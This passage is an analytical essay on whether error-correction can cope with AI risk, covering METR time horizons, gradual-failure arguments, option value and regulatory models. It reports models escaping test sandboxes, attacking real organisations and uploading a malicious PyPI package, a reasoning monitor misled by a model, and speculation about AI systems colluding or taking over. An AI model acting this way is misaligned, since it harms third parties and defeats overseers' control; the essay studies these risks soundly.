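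A task 10,000 times as long is also not 10,000 times as hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's own staff use its models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation put the length of task AI can complete at about 27 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

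The 133-fold gap is huge, but it is only about seven doublings. If performance on real work improved at METR's pace, it would reach today's extrapolated level in roughly two years, half a presidential term. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, which weakens the comparison with elections more than the gap does. If that slower growth continues, the bottom rows of the table are a better guide than the top one.

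Even the slower rates are a problem for Popper's idea that voters can judge a government after living under it. By election day, much of voters' experience with AI is of systems that companies have already replaced. A government might deserve to win on its record with the old systems but be unprepared for the new ones.

An important step in AI development might also fall between elections. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. The United States held congressional elections in November 2026 and will not hold another federal general election until November 2028. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate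 its own research sooner than he did before, but thinks a runaway acceleration afterwards is "far from inevitable" because shortages of computing power could still hold it back.

None of these growth rates measures how fast harm spreads, and democracies can correct mistakes between elections. In March 2019, American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash. Regulators can act that quickly on AI if they have the legal power and know what has happened. Finding out may be the harder part, because companies can withhold information even in a democracy with a free press. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic let the evaluators see internal evidence, then redacted most of what they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its general conclusions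 and disclose that redactions had occurred, which is better than silence, but outsiders can't check the reasoning.

### Will failures come gradually?

Many researchers accept that there will be a first critical attempt and still think people can prepare for it. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that developers can learn from failures that do not end in catastrophe, such as any takeover attempts they catch. He adds that humans sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by learning enough from lower-stakes practice.

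On this view, each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last, so developers only have to adapt their methods slightly each time. Faults show up first in one product or one company, while they are still easy to fix, and a system that tries to seize power will probably fail at an early attempt before it is capable of succeeding.

The weaknesses of current models support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and that models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A secret attempt to take control would require sound judgement over long stretches without an obvious mistake, so the 12-minute figure is reassuring here, more than METR's 27-hour figure is alarming. But the same article reports that newer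 models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were clearly below it.

A comment on the LessWrong post *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the usual answer to the gradual view. The commenter argues that however smoothly AI improves, people still have to carry lessons from the period when they can observe their failures into the period when "failure kills the observer". This is right, but it leaves open how much changes between the two periods. Someone replying to Yudkowsky's essay describes the dispute as a quantitative one about how well lessons from weaker systems transfer to stronger ones, which seems the best description. If the last safe system closely resembles the first dangerous one, gradual progress helps a great deal. At the current pace measured by METR, models released six months apart would differ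 about threefold in the length of task they can complete, which makes a close resemblance harder to count on.

There is less reason to expect failures to stay local, because when thousands of organisations run copies of one model, every copy has the same faults.

### Many systems, and human critics

Another hope is that power will stay spread over many AI systems, so that if one acts against people the others will stop it. Goldstein and Salib's point that no institution has ever had uncontested dominance gives this some historical support. The present market also supports it. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, October 2026) lists scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis of 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi and 53 for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. With scores this close, any one of those systems seems unlikely to overpower the rest.

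How much protection this gives depends on whether the systems fail independently. Suppose three systems guard against a fourth, and each has a 10% chance of failing to stop it. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. If they share a flaw, perhaps from similar training, that chance could be as high as one in ten.

A different objection, from Yudkowsky, is that superintelligent systems could bargain with one another and would all do better by dividing up the world than by protecting the humans in it. This is speculation about systems that don't exist, and it assumes that none of them cares about people. It is still a fair warning against assuming that a balance of power among AI systems automatically protects people outside it.

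The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper, offers a more basic reason for confidence. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that humans are "universal explainers," able in principle to understand anything that any being can explain. Another mind might have more speed or memory, but people can use computers to extend theirs. His followers conclude that no AI could put itself beyond human criticism, and many of them add that today's models do not create explanations at all. If they are right, Rost's worry that overseers may no longer understand what they oversee is mistaken.

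Deutsch may well be right about what people can understand in principle, but to correct a mistake they have to understand it in time. A chess player can lose to a computer and later come to understand every move it made by studying the game. Similarly, an AI system that acted within hours could do permanent damage even if human critics would have understood it perfectly in a month. Deutsch's answer is that people can use computers to keep up. That means relying on other AI systems, so people's safety again depends on whether those systems fail independently.

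### What experts estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey to ask AI researchers about such outcomes, conducted in autumn 2023 with 2,778 respondents. One group gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean about 16%. A different group estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. A single cause can't be more likely than all causes combined, so the researchers evidently did not have precise probabilities in mind.

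The wording is still useful here, because permanent disempowerment would be an unrecoverable mistake even if everyone survived it. Neither question had a deadline.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the probability of a narrower outcome, human extinction caused by AI by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median estimate was 3% among experts on AI risk and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects.

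Both sets of answers are old for this field. Rost notes that in the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave machines an even chance of reaching high-level intelligence by 2047. Lifland and colleagues now put the chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The definitions differ, and Lifland's group expects faster progress than most, but researchers who thought they had about 25 years to prepare might answer differently today.

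If a total risk of 5% were spread evenly over a hundred decisions, each would carry a risk of about 0.05%, far below the 1% used earlier as an illustration. Yudkowsky and Soares instead think most of the danger lies in one decision, when somebody first relies on untested control over a system strong enough to win.

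## Can smaller failures teach enough to prevent the last one?

People can discover a mistake without suffering it. Engineers find some errors by checking calculations, some by testing parts until they break, and some through near misses. If people can find the faults in their plans for AI in these ways, they may avoid the unrecoverable mistake, and the error-correction argument still holds. This is the best reply Popper's followers can give to Yudkowsky and Soares, and most of it comes from Popper himself.

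### Theories that die in our place

Popper thought that all living things learn by trial and error, and that most of them die from their errors. In the opening chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) described criticism as a way to make our theories "suffer in our stead". People who treat a false belief as a guess can argue about it, test it and drop it, but people who hold it dogmatically may perish with it. He mentioned a story about an Indian community that disappeared because it held all life to be holy, including tigers.

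*Reason or Revolution?* (Popper, 1970) extended the idea to politics. A harmful mutation usually disappears because the organism that carries it dies. Once people had language, they could write a theory down and show that it was wrong "without killing the author", and Popper wanted criticism to replace violence in the same way. In a 1972 radio talk, included in *All Life is Problem Solving* (Popper, 1999), he compared an amoeba with Einstein. An amoeba's expectations are part of its body, so a wrong one can kill it. Einstein wrote his theory down, so he could look for faults in it and survive if he found any. Popper added that scientists arrange the conditions most likely to make a theory fail, rather than waiting for it to be refuted.

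Argument can replace a great deal of dangerous trial and error, but people don't know beforehand which of their arguments contains a mistake. Physicists worried that the first atomic test, in 1945, might ignite the atmosphere, but Hans Bethe and others calculated beforehand that it could not. In 1954, the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

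Popper's view that passed tests never prove a theory also applies to tests of AI controls. Testers who catch an AI system misbehaving learn that its controls are not good enough, but testers who catch nothing learn much less. They could settle whether the controls would hold on a system strong enough to win a conflict with humanity only by running a test that they might not survive. In his 1962 chapter, Popper acknowledged in passing that learning from a mistake requires surviving it. When nature refutes a theory, he wrote, "if we live we may try again". By the end of his life he took seriously the possibility that people would not survive. In a preface dated July 1994, he wrote that, now that nuclear weapons existed, the only alternative to a lawful peace between states was annihilation.

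### How much learning is enough

The survival formula given earlier assumed that the risk of an unrecoverable mistake stays the same from one decision to the next. Suppose instead that each decision produces a survivable failure, and that people learn enough from it to cut the next risk by a tenth. The risk starts at 1%, then falls to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. Added together, the risks come to

0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 + … = 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1

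and the chance of getting through every decision, however many there are, is

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.46%

With a constant risk of 1%, the same chance would fall towards zero. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out this example in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, using centuries instead of decisions, and *What is existential security* reproduces his calculations. When the risk shrinks with each decision, about two thirds of the total risk falls in the first ten, so people would face most of the danger before they had learned very much.

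The result depends on how fast people learn as well as on where they start. The total is roughly the starting risk divided by the size of each cut, which gives these chances of never making an unrecoverable mistake:

| Starting risk | Each failure cuts the next risk by 10% | by 5% | by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |

Ord had some grounds for thinking that risk could keep falling without ever-greater effort. Research into dangers, and institutions for managing them, help with later threats as well as present ones, and there may be a limited number of dangerous technologies left to invent. For now, though, AI systems keep becoming more capable. If each generation is 12% more dangerous than the last and people learn enough to cut the danger by 10%, the risk still grows by 0.8%, because 1.12 × 0.9 = 1.008. The cuts in the table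 therefore have to be net reductions, after counting the danger the technology adds.

The calculation also assumes that small failures have the same causes as the large one. Suppose that nine tenths of the starting 1% risk comes from faults that show up in small failures, and the other tenth comes from a hidden fault that appears only in a system strong enough to win. Learning reduces only the first part. The chance of getting through 100 decisions is then about 83%, and of getting through 1,000 about 34%. Over enough decisions, even a small hidden part accounts for most of the risk. Yudkowsky thinks the hidden part is most of the danger, while Carlsmith and others who expect gradual progress think that people can uncover much of it early.

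### Releasing AI a little at a time

OpenAI has based its release policy on the gradual view. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would deploy less powerful versions of its technology first, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025) explains the reasoning more fully. If human-level AI arrived in one leap, the only way to practise for it would be to treat today's systems as more dangerous than they seem, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it held back GPT-2 for some months. The company has since come to expect a continuous series of systems, in which developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. This is piecemeal engineering applied to software, and OpenAI deserves credit for openly stating its assumption that progress will be continuous.

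The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best general case for such a policy in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He attacked a rule he called "trial without error", which forbids trying anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. Nobody can give that guarantee without having tried, so the rule forbids nearly everything new. It also preserves existing dangers, since a country that blocks a risky new drug keeps the disease the drug might have cured. People also discover fewer of their errors when they run fewer trials.

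Wildavsky's argument is strong when the errors are survivable. A company that never let outsiders use its models would know less about how they fail. But he argues for accepting errors because people can use what they learn the next time, which they can't do after an unrecoverable mistake. He gives good reasons for many small releases, but hardly any for a step that might be such a mistake.

### What the failures of 2026 taught, and to whom

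On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own tests, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

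The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment run by an outside partner had left the connection open. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of code for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour, before PyPI's automatic defences removed it.

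Anthropic ran these tests to find out how dangerous its models were. Popper's substitute for harmful trial and error works only if a theory can fail its test without hurting anyone, and here the test itself caused the harm. Testing AI systems becomes more like using them as the systems become more capable.

Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. This fits poorly with Popper's political theory, in which the people a policy harms are the ones who complain about it. It fits better with his argument in the 1970 essay that science owes its objectivity to its "public and competitive character", and that scientists are no more impartial than anyone else. Within three days of OpenAI publishing an embarrassing failure, Anthropic had searched its own records and found three more, which it might not have looked for if OpenAI had kept quiet.

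Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR to examine. It dated from January, about three months before the earliest of the others. Anthropic reported in September that all four had happened in exercises built by the same partner, each with an unintended internet connection. If anyone had noticed the January intrusion at the time, the company would probably have closed the connection and prevented the other three. It went undiscovered for about seven months. At the pace METR measured, the length of the tasks AI can complete nearly quadruples in that time. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

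Anthropic also had to revise its first explanation. In July it judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had arguably reasonable grounds for thinking that what they found was a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. Investigators had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, adding signs that the systems were real, and it kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable.

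Further work also weakened the most hopeful finding from July. The newest of the three models had stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, and Anthropic had offered this as one reason for cautious optimism. When investigators reran that model, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the good result may have been luck. The company's account was corrected after six more weeks of work, which supports the case for criticism, but both early errors had made the findings look more reassuring than they were.

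Some things did improve. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began and later set stricter rules for outside partners. It admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it added tests for the behaviour. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That is a large improvement, but a 30% rate is still alarming, and a simulation may not predict how the newer models would behave on the real internet.

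The most useful finding about shared causes concerned monitoring. Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning after the event. This monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it concluded from the reasoning that the systems were simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen did catch the behaviour. A more powerful model whose stated reasons misled its overseers could do far more damage, so finding this weakness with little harm done supports the gradual view. But Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task, so the incidents provide little evidence about the failure Yudkowsky fears most, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to win.

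Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

It would be better still to catch a problem before it does any harm. Suppose a company shelves a new model because it does badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Criticism would then have worked as Popper hoped, because the claim that the model was fit for release would have failed a test before the public used it. But if companies set the standard, run the tests and make the decision themselves, one in more of a hurry might see the same results and release the model anyway.

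### Who has to be told

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn TWA's. Two years later American aviation authorities set up a confidential system, run by NASA, to collect reports of near misses from every airline.

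Two American states have passed laws requiring AI companies to report some of their failures, so the public no longer has to rely entirely on voluntary disclosure. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

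But SB 53 defines a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to Anthropic, the intrusions injured nobody and involved no concealment, so the company probably had no duty to report them under SB 53. A similar rule for airlines would have covered the TWA crash but not United's earlier narrow escape, even though learning from that escape could have prevented the crash.

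Companies also cannot report what they have not noticed, as with the January intrusion. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only an anonymised summary each year. Confidentiality probably encourages candour, as it does in aviation. But a year is a long time for one company to wait to hear about another's mistake, since it covers more than three doublings at METR's pace.

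### A democracy's nuclear near misses

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied how well the United States had learned from near misses with nuclear weapons. He compared two theories. According to one, organisations can run hazardous systems almost without accidents if they have good design, backups and a habit of learning. According to the other, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, complex and tightly connected systems will sooner or later fail in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan found that the history of American nuclear weapons fitted Perrow's theory better.

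Several of his cases come from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters believing war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. Someone was running a test tape that simulated an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979, data from a training exercise again got into the live warning system, and for some minutes officers saw what looked like a massive Soviet attack.

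Sagan attributed the poor learning mainly to the interests of the people involved. Those who knew most about a mistake were often the ones who would be blamed for it, so they had reason to play it down. Commanders could treat a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked. Secrecy kept outsiders from checking, and Sagan had to piece together much of the story decades later from declassified files and interviews. The forces did learn some things. After a bomber on a routine airborne patrol broke up over Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and dropped four hydrogen bombs, the Air Force cut back the patrols. But it kept flying them with nuclear weapons until 1968, when another bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland.

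America had elections, congressional hearings and a free press through all of this, but they helped little with failures that voters and reporters did not know about. The absence of an accidental nuclear war does not show whether the nuclear forces were safe or lucky, since either would explain it. A country's openness would likewise do little to correct failures in AI work done in secret. AI companies already have commercial secrets, and they will have military ones too if governments come to treat advanced models as weapons.

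### Would a small disaster lead to a halt?

Sometimes the right lesson from a failure is to stop developing a technology. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, consider four ways humanity might survive powerful AI, one of which is a worldwide ban on making systems more capable. They think an accident could lead to such a ban if it was large enough, AI had clearly caused it, and developers could not easily prevent a repeat by adjusting the system. The explosion of the Hindenburg ended the age of airships, and the Three Mile Island accident badly damaged the American nuclear industry even though it injured nobody. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and this hasn't led people to give them up or stopped drivers from buying bigger ones.

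The 2026 intrusions fail at least two of these tests. They did little damage, and better isolation of the test machines would have prevented the ones Anthropic disclosed. Companies learned to run safer tests and kept building more capable models. A worse accident might have more effect, though governments that believe they are in a race may continue anyway.

If accidents can bring about a ban, then preventing them can make a later catastrophe more likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety measure stops it, so nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. They suggest that safety researchers should put less effort into preventing accidents and more into "accident leveraging", which means raising the chance that an accident or near accident leads to a ban.

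Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, give the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. If she asks for chalk when she is four feet up, it would be wrong to give it to her, because it would only help her climb higher before she falls. They argue that if an AI disaster is certain, and safety work delays it until AI is more powerful, safety work makes the disaster worse. They do not accept that people could avoid this outcome by learning from the first failure, because the same reasoning applies to each later climb, and the fallible people and organisations who would have to apply the lessons may not keep up with the technology.

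The climber's fall is certain only by assumption. Suppose safety work has some chance *s* of preventing the final disaster, and an early accident, if not prevented, has some chance *h* of leading to a lasting ban. Safety work then offers the better chance of survival whenever *s* is greater than *h*, and it also saves the victims of the early accident. Nobody knows either number, but there is little reason to think *h* is high, since Cappelen and colleagues themselves point out that none of their historical examples has restrained a technology for anything like a thousand years.

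The story of the city also assumes that its narrow escape changes nothing, although the paper accepts that near accidents might be enough to bring about a ban. People who prevented the disaster could then publicize how close it came, which is a reason for reporting laws to cover near misses.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in a reply to *AI Survival Stories*, argues that it would be wrong for a regulator to go easy on safety rules in the hope that an accident will win support for a ban, because this would use the victims merely as a means to protect other people. She also doubts that accidents give warning of every kind of danger. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had spent years reducing their cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure was bad enough to bring in stricter rules until the whole system had become fragile. Dependence on AI could build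 up in the same way across companies, armies and public services. Central banks responded to the crisis by making more use of stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a severe shock. Vredenburgh thinks governments need similar ways of measuring how vulnerable societies are to AI.

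## When does irreversibility give a reason to wait?

People have a reason to put off an irreversible step when they expect to learn something in the meantime that could change their minds. Economists worked this out in the 1970s while studying land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analyzed whether to develop a wild area. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, analyzed whether to destroy public forests to build a ring road around Paris. If the city kept the forests and later regretted it, it could still build the road, whereas destroying them would be irreversible.

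Planners often handle uncertainty by comparing the average benefit of the road with the average benefit of the forest and choosing the larger. Henry proved that this leads them to take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk. The comparison leaves out option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until the planner knows more.

Environmental economists often call the value of waiting to learn more "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, it arises only when uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn occur together. If nobody will know any more next year than today, waiting a year has no option value.

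The rule has exceptions when the choice is how much to do, not just whether to act. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the rule holds more widely than economists had recognised but can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

### A worked example

Suppose a government can deploy a new AI system now or one period later. There is a 90% chance that the system is good, which is worth 100, and a 10% chance that it does permanent harm, which is worth −600. Not deploying it is worth 0. Benefits that arrive one period later are worth 90% as much.

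| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 | 30 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0.9 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0) | 81 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0.9 × 30 | 27 |
| Deploy now, if the harm can be undone for a loss of 60 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 60 | 84 |

Deploying now is worth 30 on average. Waiting is worth 81, because a government that learns the truth will deploy the system only if it is good. Waiting without learning anything would be worth 27, so the delay loses 30 − 27 = 3 and the information adds 81 − 27 = 54. If the government were certain to learn the answer by the end, even waiting ten periods would be slightly better than deploying at once.

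Usually the answer is not certain. If waiting reveals the truth only with probability *q*, its value is

0.9 × [*q* × 90 + (1 − *q*) × 30] = 27 + 54*q*

This exceeds 30 once *q* is above about 6%. With stakes this lopsided, a small chance of learning is enough to justify the delay.

The last row of the table shows the case where the harm is reversible. If the government can undo the harm at a total loss of 60, deploying now is worth 84, which is more than waiting is worth even when waiting is certain to reveal the truth. Deploying now is better than waiting whenever the total loss is below 90, so a reversible harm can cause a large loss and still give no reason to wait.

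A very large loss can justify caution even if the government would learn nothing by waiting. If the loss were greater than 900, deploying would have a negative expected value, and the government should refuse for as long as the odds stayed the same. That reason for refusing includes no date at which to reconsider, whereas option value is a reason to wait until the government learns something in particular.

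The calculation does not include voters, courts or newspapers, so a dictator who faced these numbers would have the same reason to wait as an elected government. A democracy with only a 5% chance of learning anything would have no reason to wait. A country's political system might affect how much it learns and whether it acts on the result, but that claim needs separate support.

### Learning by waiting

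*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning from one decision to a whole economy. In the model, every industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and the more capable it is when that happens, the more harm it does. Some of the industries that have switched will then be unable to switch back. People learn about the risk simply by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely.

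An industry should switch once its extra output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. The least dangerous industries should therefore go first, and adoption should typically start slowly and speed up later. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that, when the possible harm is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay hardly matters by comparison. If the possible harm is small, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

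As an illustration, they assumed a 20% chance that a disaster will occur, on average after 20 years, and a 50% chance that an industry using the technology cannot switch back. They set the harm at one to five times the industry's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year instead, it should take almost 60.

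These figures are not a realistic timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that both technologies start out equally good, so at first no industry would gain by switching. With the slower growth rate, their formula implies no adoption for roughly the first 18 years, but people already find AI useful.

Their assumption about learning matters even more. Under it, the estimated chance that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to about 3% after 40 years without one. That drop is reasonable for harms such as disinformation or cyberattacks, which would probably have appeared by then, but much less so for a hidden fault that appears only in systems strong enough to win a conflict with humanity.

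Without regulation, companies in this model adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt it across industries in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax slows adoption in every industry without changing the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest also temporarily banning the technology in the industries where it could do the most harm.

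### Learning by use

The economist Joshua Gans changed the assumption about learning and came to quite different conclusions. In Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, people may discover a harm only by using AI, and the more widely they use it, the more likely they are to discover it. He calls the alternative, in which they learn without using it, "lab learning". Compared with a world in which nobody learns anything, the chance to learn changes the best rate of early adoption as follows:

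| | People can reverse adoption | People cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| They learn only by using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may try a little |
| They learn without using it | No change | Optimists slow down; no change for pessimists |

An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without expecting to learn more about its risks. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 3. Later benefits are again multiplied by 0.9. Without learning, AI is worth adopting only if the chance of harm is below a third. If one period of full use would reveal whether AI is harmful, and people could then stop, it is worth trying if that chance is below about 49%.

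When people can't stop using AI once they adopt it, those who discover a harm by using it are stuck with that harm. In Gans's model, if a fraction *x* of the economy adopts AI early, the early adopters discover a harm with probability *x*, and the remaining 1 − *x* can then avoid it. The value of learning is therefore proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). It is zero with no early adoption, because nobody learns anything, and zero with full adoption, because nobody is left to protect.

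Gans is right that some harms appear only in use. A social media algorithm may seem harmless in a laboratory test but change how people behave once millions use it. He mostly considers ordinary harms of this kind, such as lost jobs and misinformation, and largely sets aside catastrophic risks.

In the worked example, suppose the government tries the system at a tenth of full scale, and the trial always reveals the truth. If the trial's benefits and harms are also a tenth as large, the trial and what follows are worth about 76, nearly as much as waiting and learning the truth. But if a tenth-scale trial can do the full 600 of harm, the plan is worth only about 22, which is less than deploying the whole system at once. A small trial is a good way to learn only if its worst outcome is small too, and Wildavsky's case for many small trials depends on this condition.

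### A speed limit that moves

In practice people learn both by waiting and by using a technology, and the company developing it often knows more than its regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model this situation in *Technology Speed Limits*. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and has more reason than society to take risks, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure.

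Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that the regulator can protect herself best with an adjustable limit on how far the firm may scale up. In each period she sets the limit by asking what she would do if she controlled the technology herself, and she adjusts it as she learns more. They call this rule robust because it gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm knows and however reckless it is.

If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than choose the pace herself, and the cap lets her do that. If the firm knows more, it may stay below the cap because it expects bad news and wants to keep the chance to stop. The firm cares less about harm than society does, so if waiting is worthwhile for the firm, it is worthwhile for society too. The firm's private knowledge can therefore make the result better than the regulator's own choice would have been, but not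 worse.

The adjustable speed limit has another advantage. When the technology comes in a limited number of levels, this limit is the only robust rule that the regulator will never have reason to replace. If she announced a schedule of taxes instead, she might later prefer a different one, and companies that expected her to change it would act accordingly. A rule she can keep to is especially useful when the pressure to relax it will grow with profits.

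The best guaranteed result may still be a bad one. If the regulator knows little about the danger, she may set the cap too high, and the firm may scale up all the way to it. She must also be able to measure how far the firm has scaled up and stop it at the cap. The model has a single firm, so it leaves out rivals who do not wait.

### When nobody knows how well safety research works

Waiting can give people time to make a technology safer, as well as to find out how dangerous it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds when the danger may shrink over time. In that case, the time needed depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

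Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asked what a regulator can promise without knowing the risk of permanently losing control of AI. The regulator wants to keep the monthly chance of this below a ceiling and to have no stage of development arrive more than 12 months late. The model's numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose example of a ceiling is 1% a month for each company.

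Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together would take at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay extends that to 30. Keeping both promises is therefore impossible unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2 divided by 30). It actually has to be more productive than that, because the company also needs computing power to develop the system.

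Gan proposes doing safety research first. Computing power quadruples every year in this scenario, so a company that starts a year late can repeat the original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. In one version of the plan, at the lowest productivity that allows both promises to be kept, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two.

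The 75% figure is a pessimistic judgement, and an 8% chance of permanently losing control would still be terrible. Gan's more dependable result is that a regulator can't guarantee both safety and a short delay without some evidence that safety research works. If the research works poorly, staying under the same ceiling could require years of delay.

In the model, a pause stops the danger that comes from developing a stronger system, but only while the pause lasts. It doesn't stop the danger from systems already in use, so stretching development over a longer period exposes people to more of that danger. A pause has to produce enough safety research to make up for this added exposure.

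### Two objections to precaution

In the worked example, not deploying the system was worth exactly 0, a value David Deutsch would reject. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he describes the precautionary principle as avoiding everything not known to be safe, and he objects that it assumes existing knowledge is safe. He considers it as much a gamble to stop inventing things as to continue, because people who stop may die of a disease or an asteroid impact that they could have learned to prevent.

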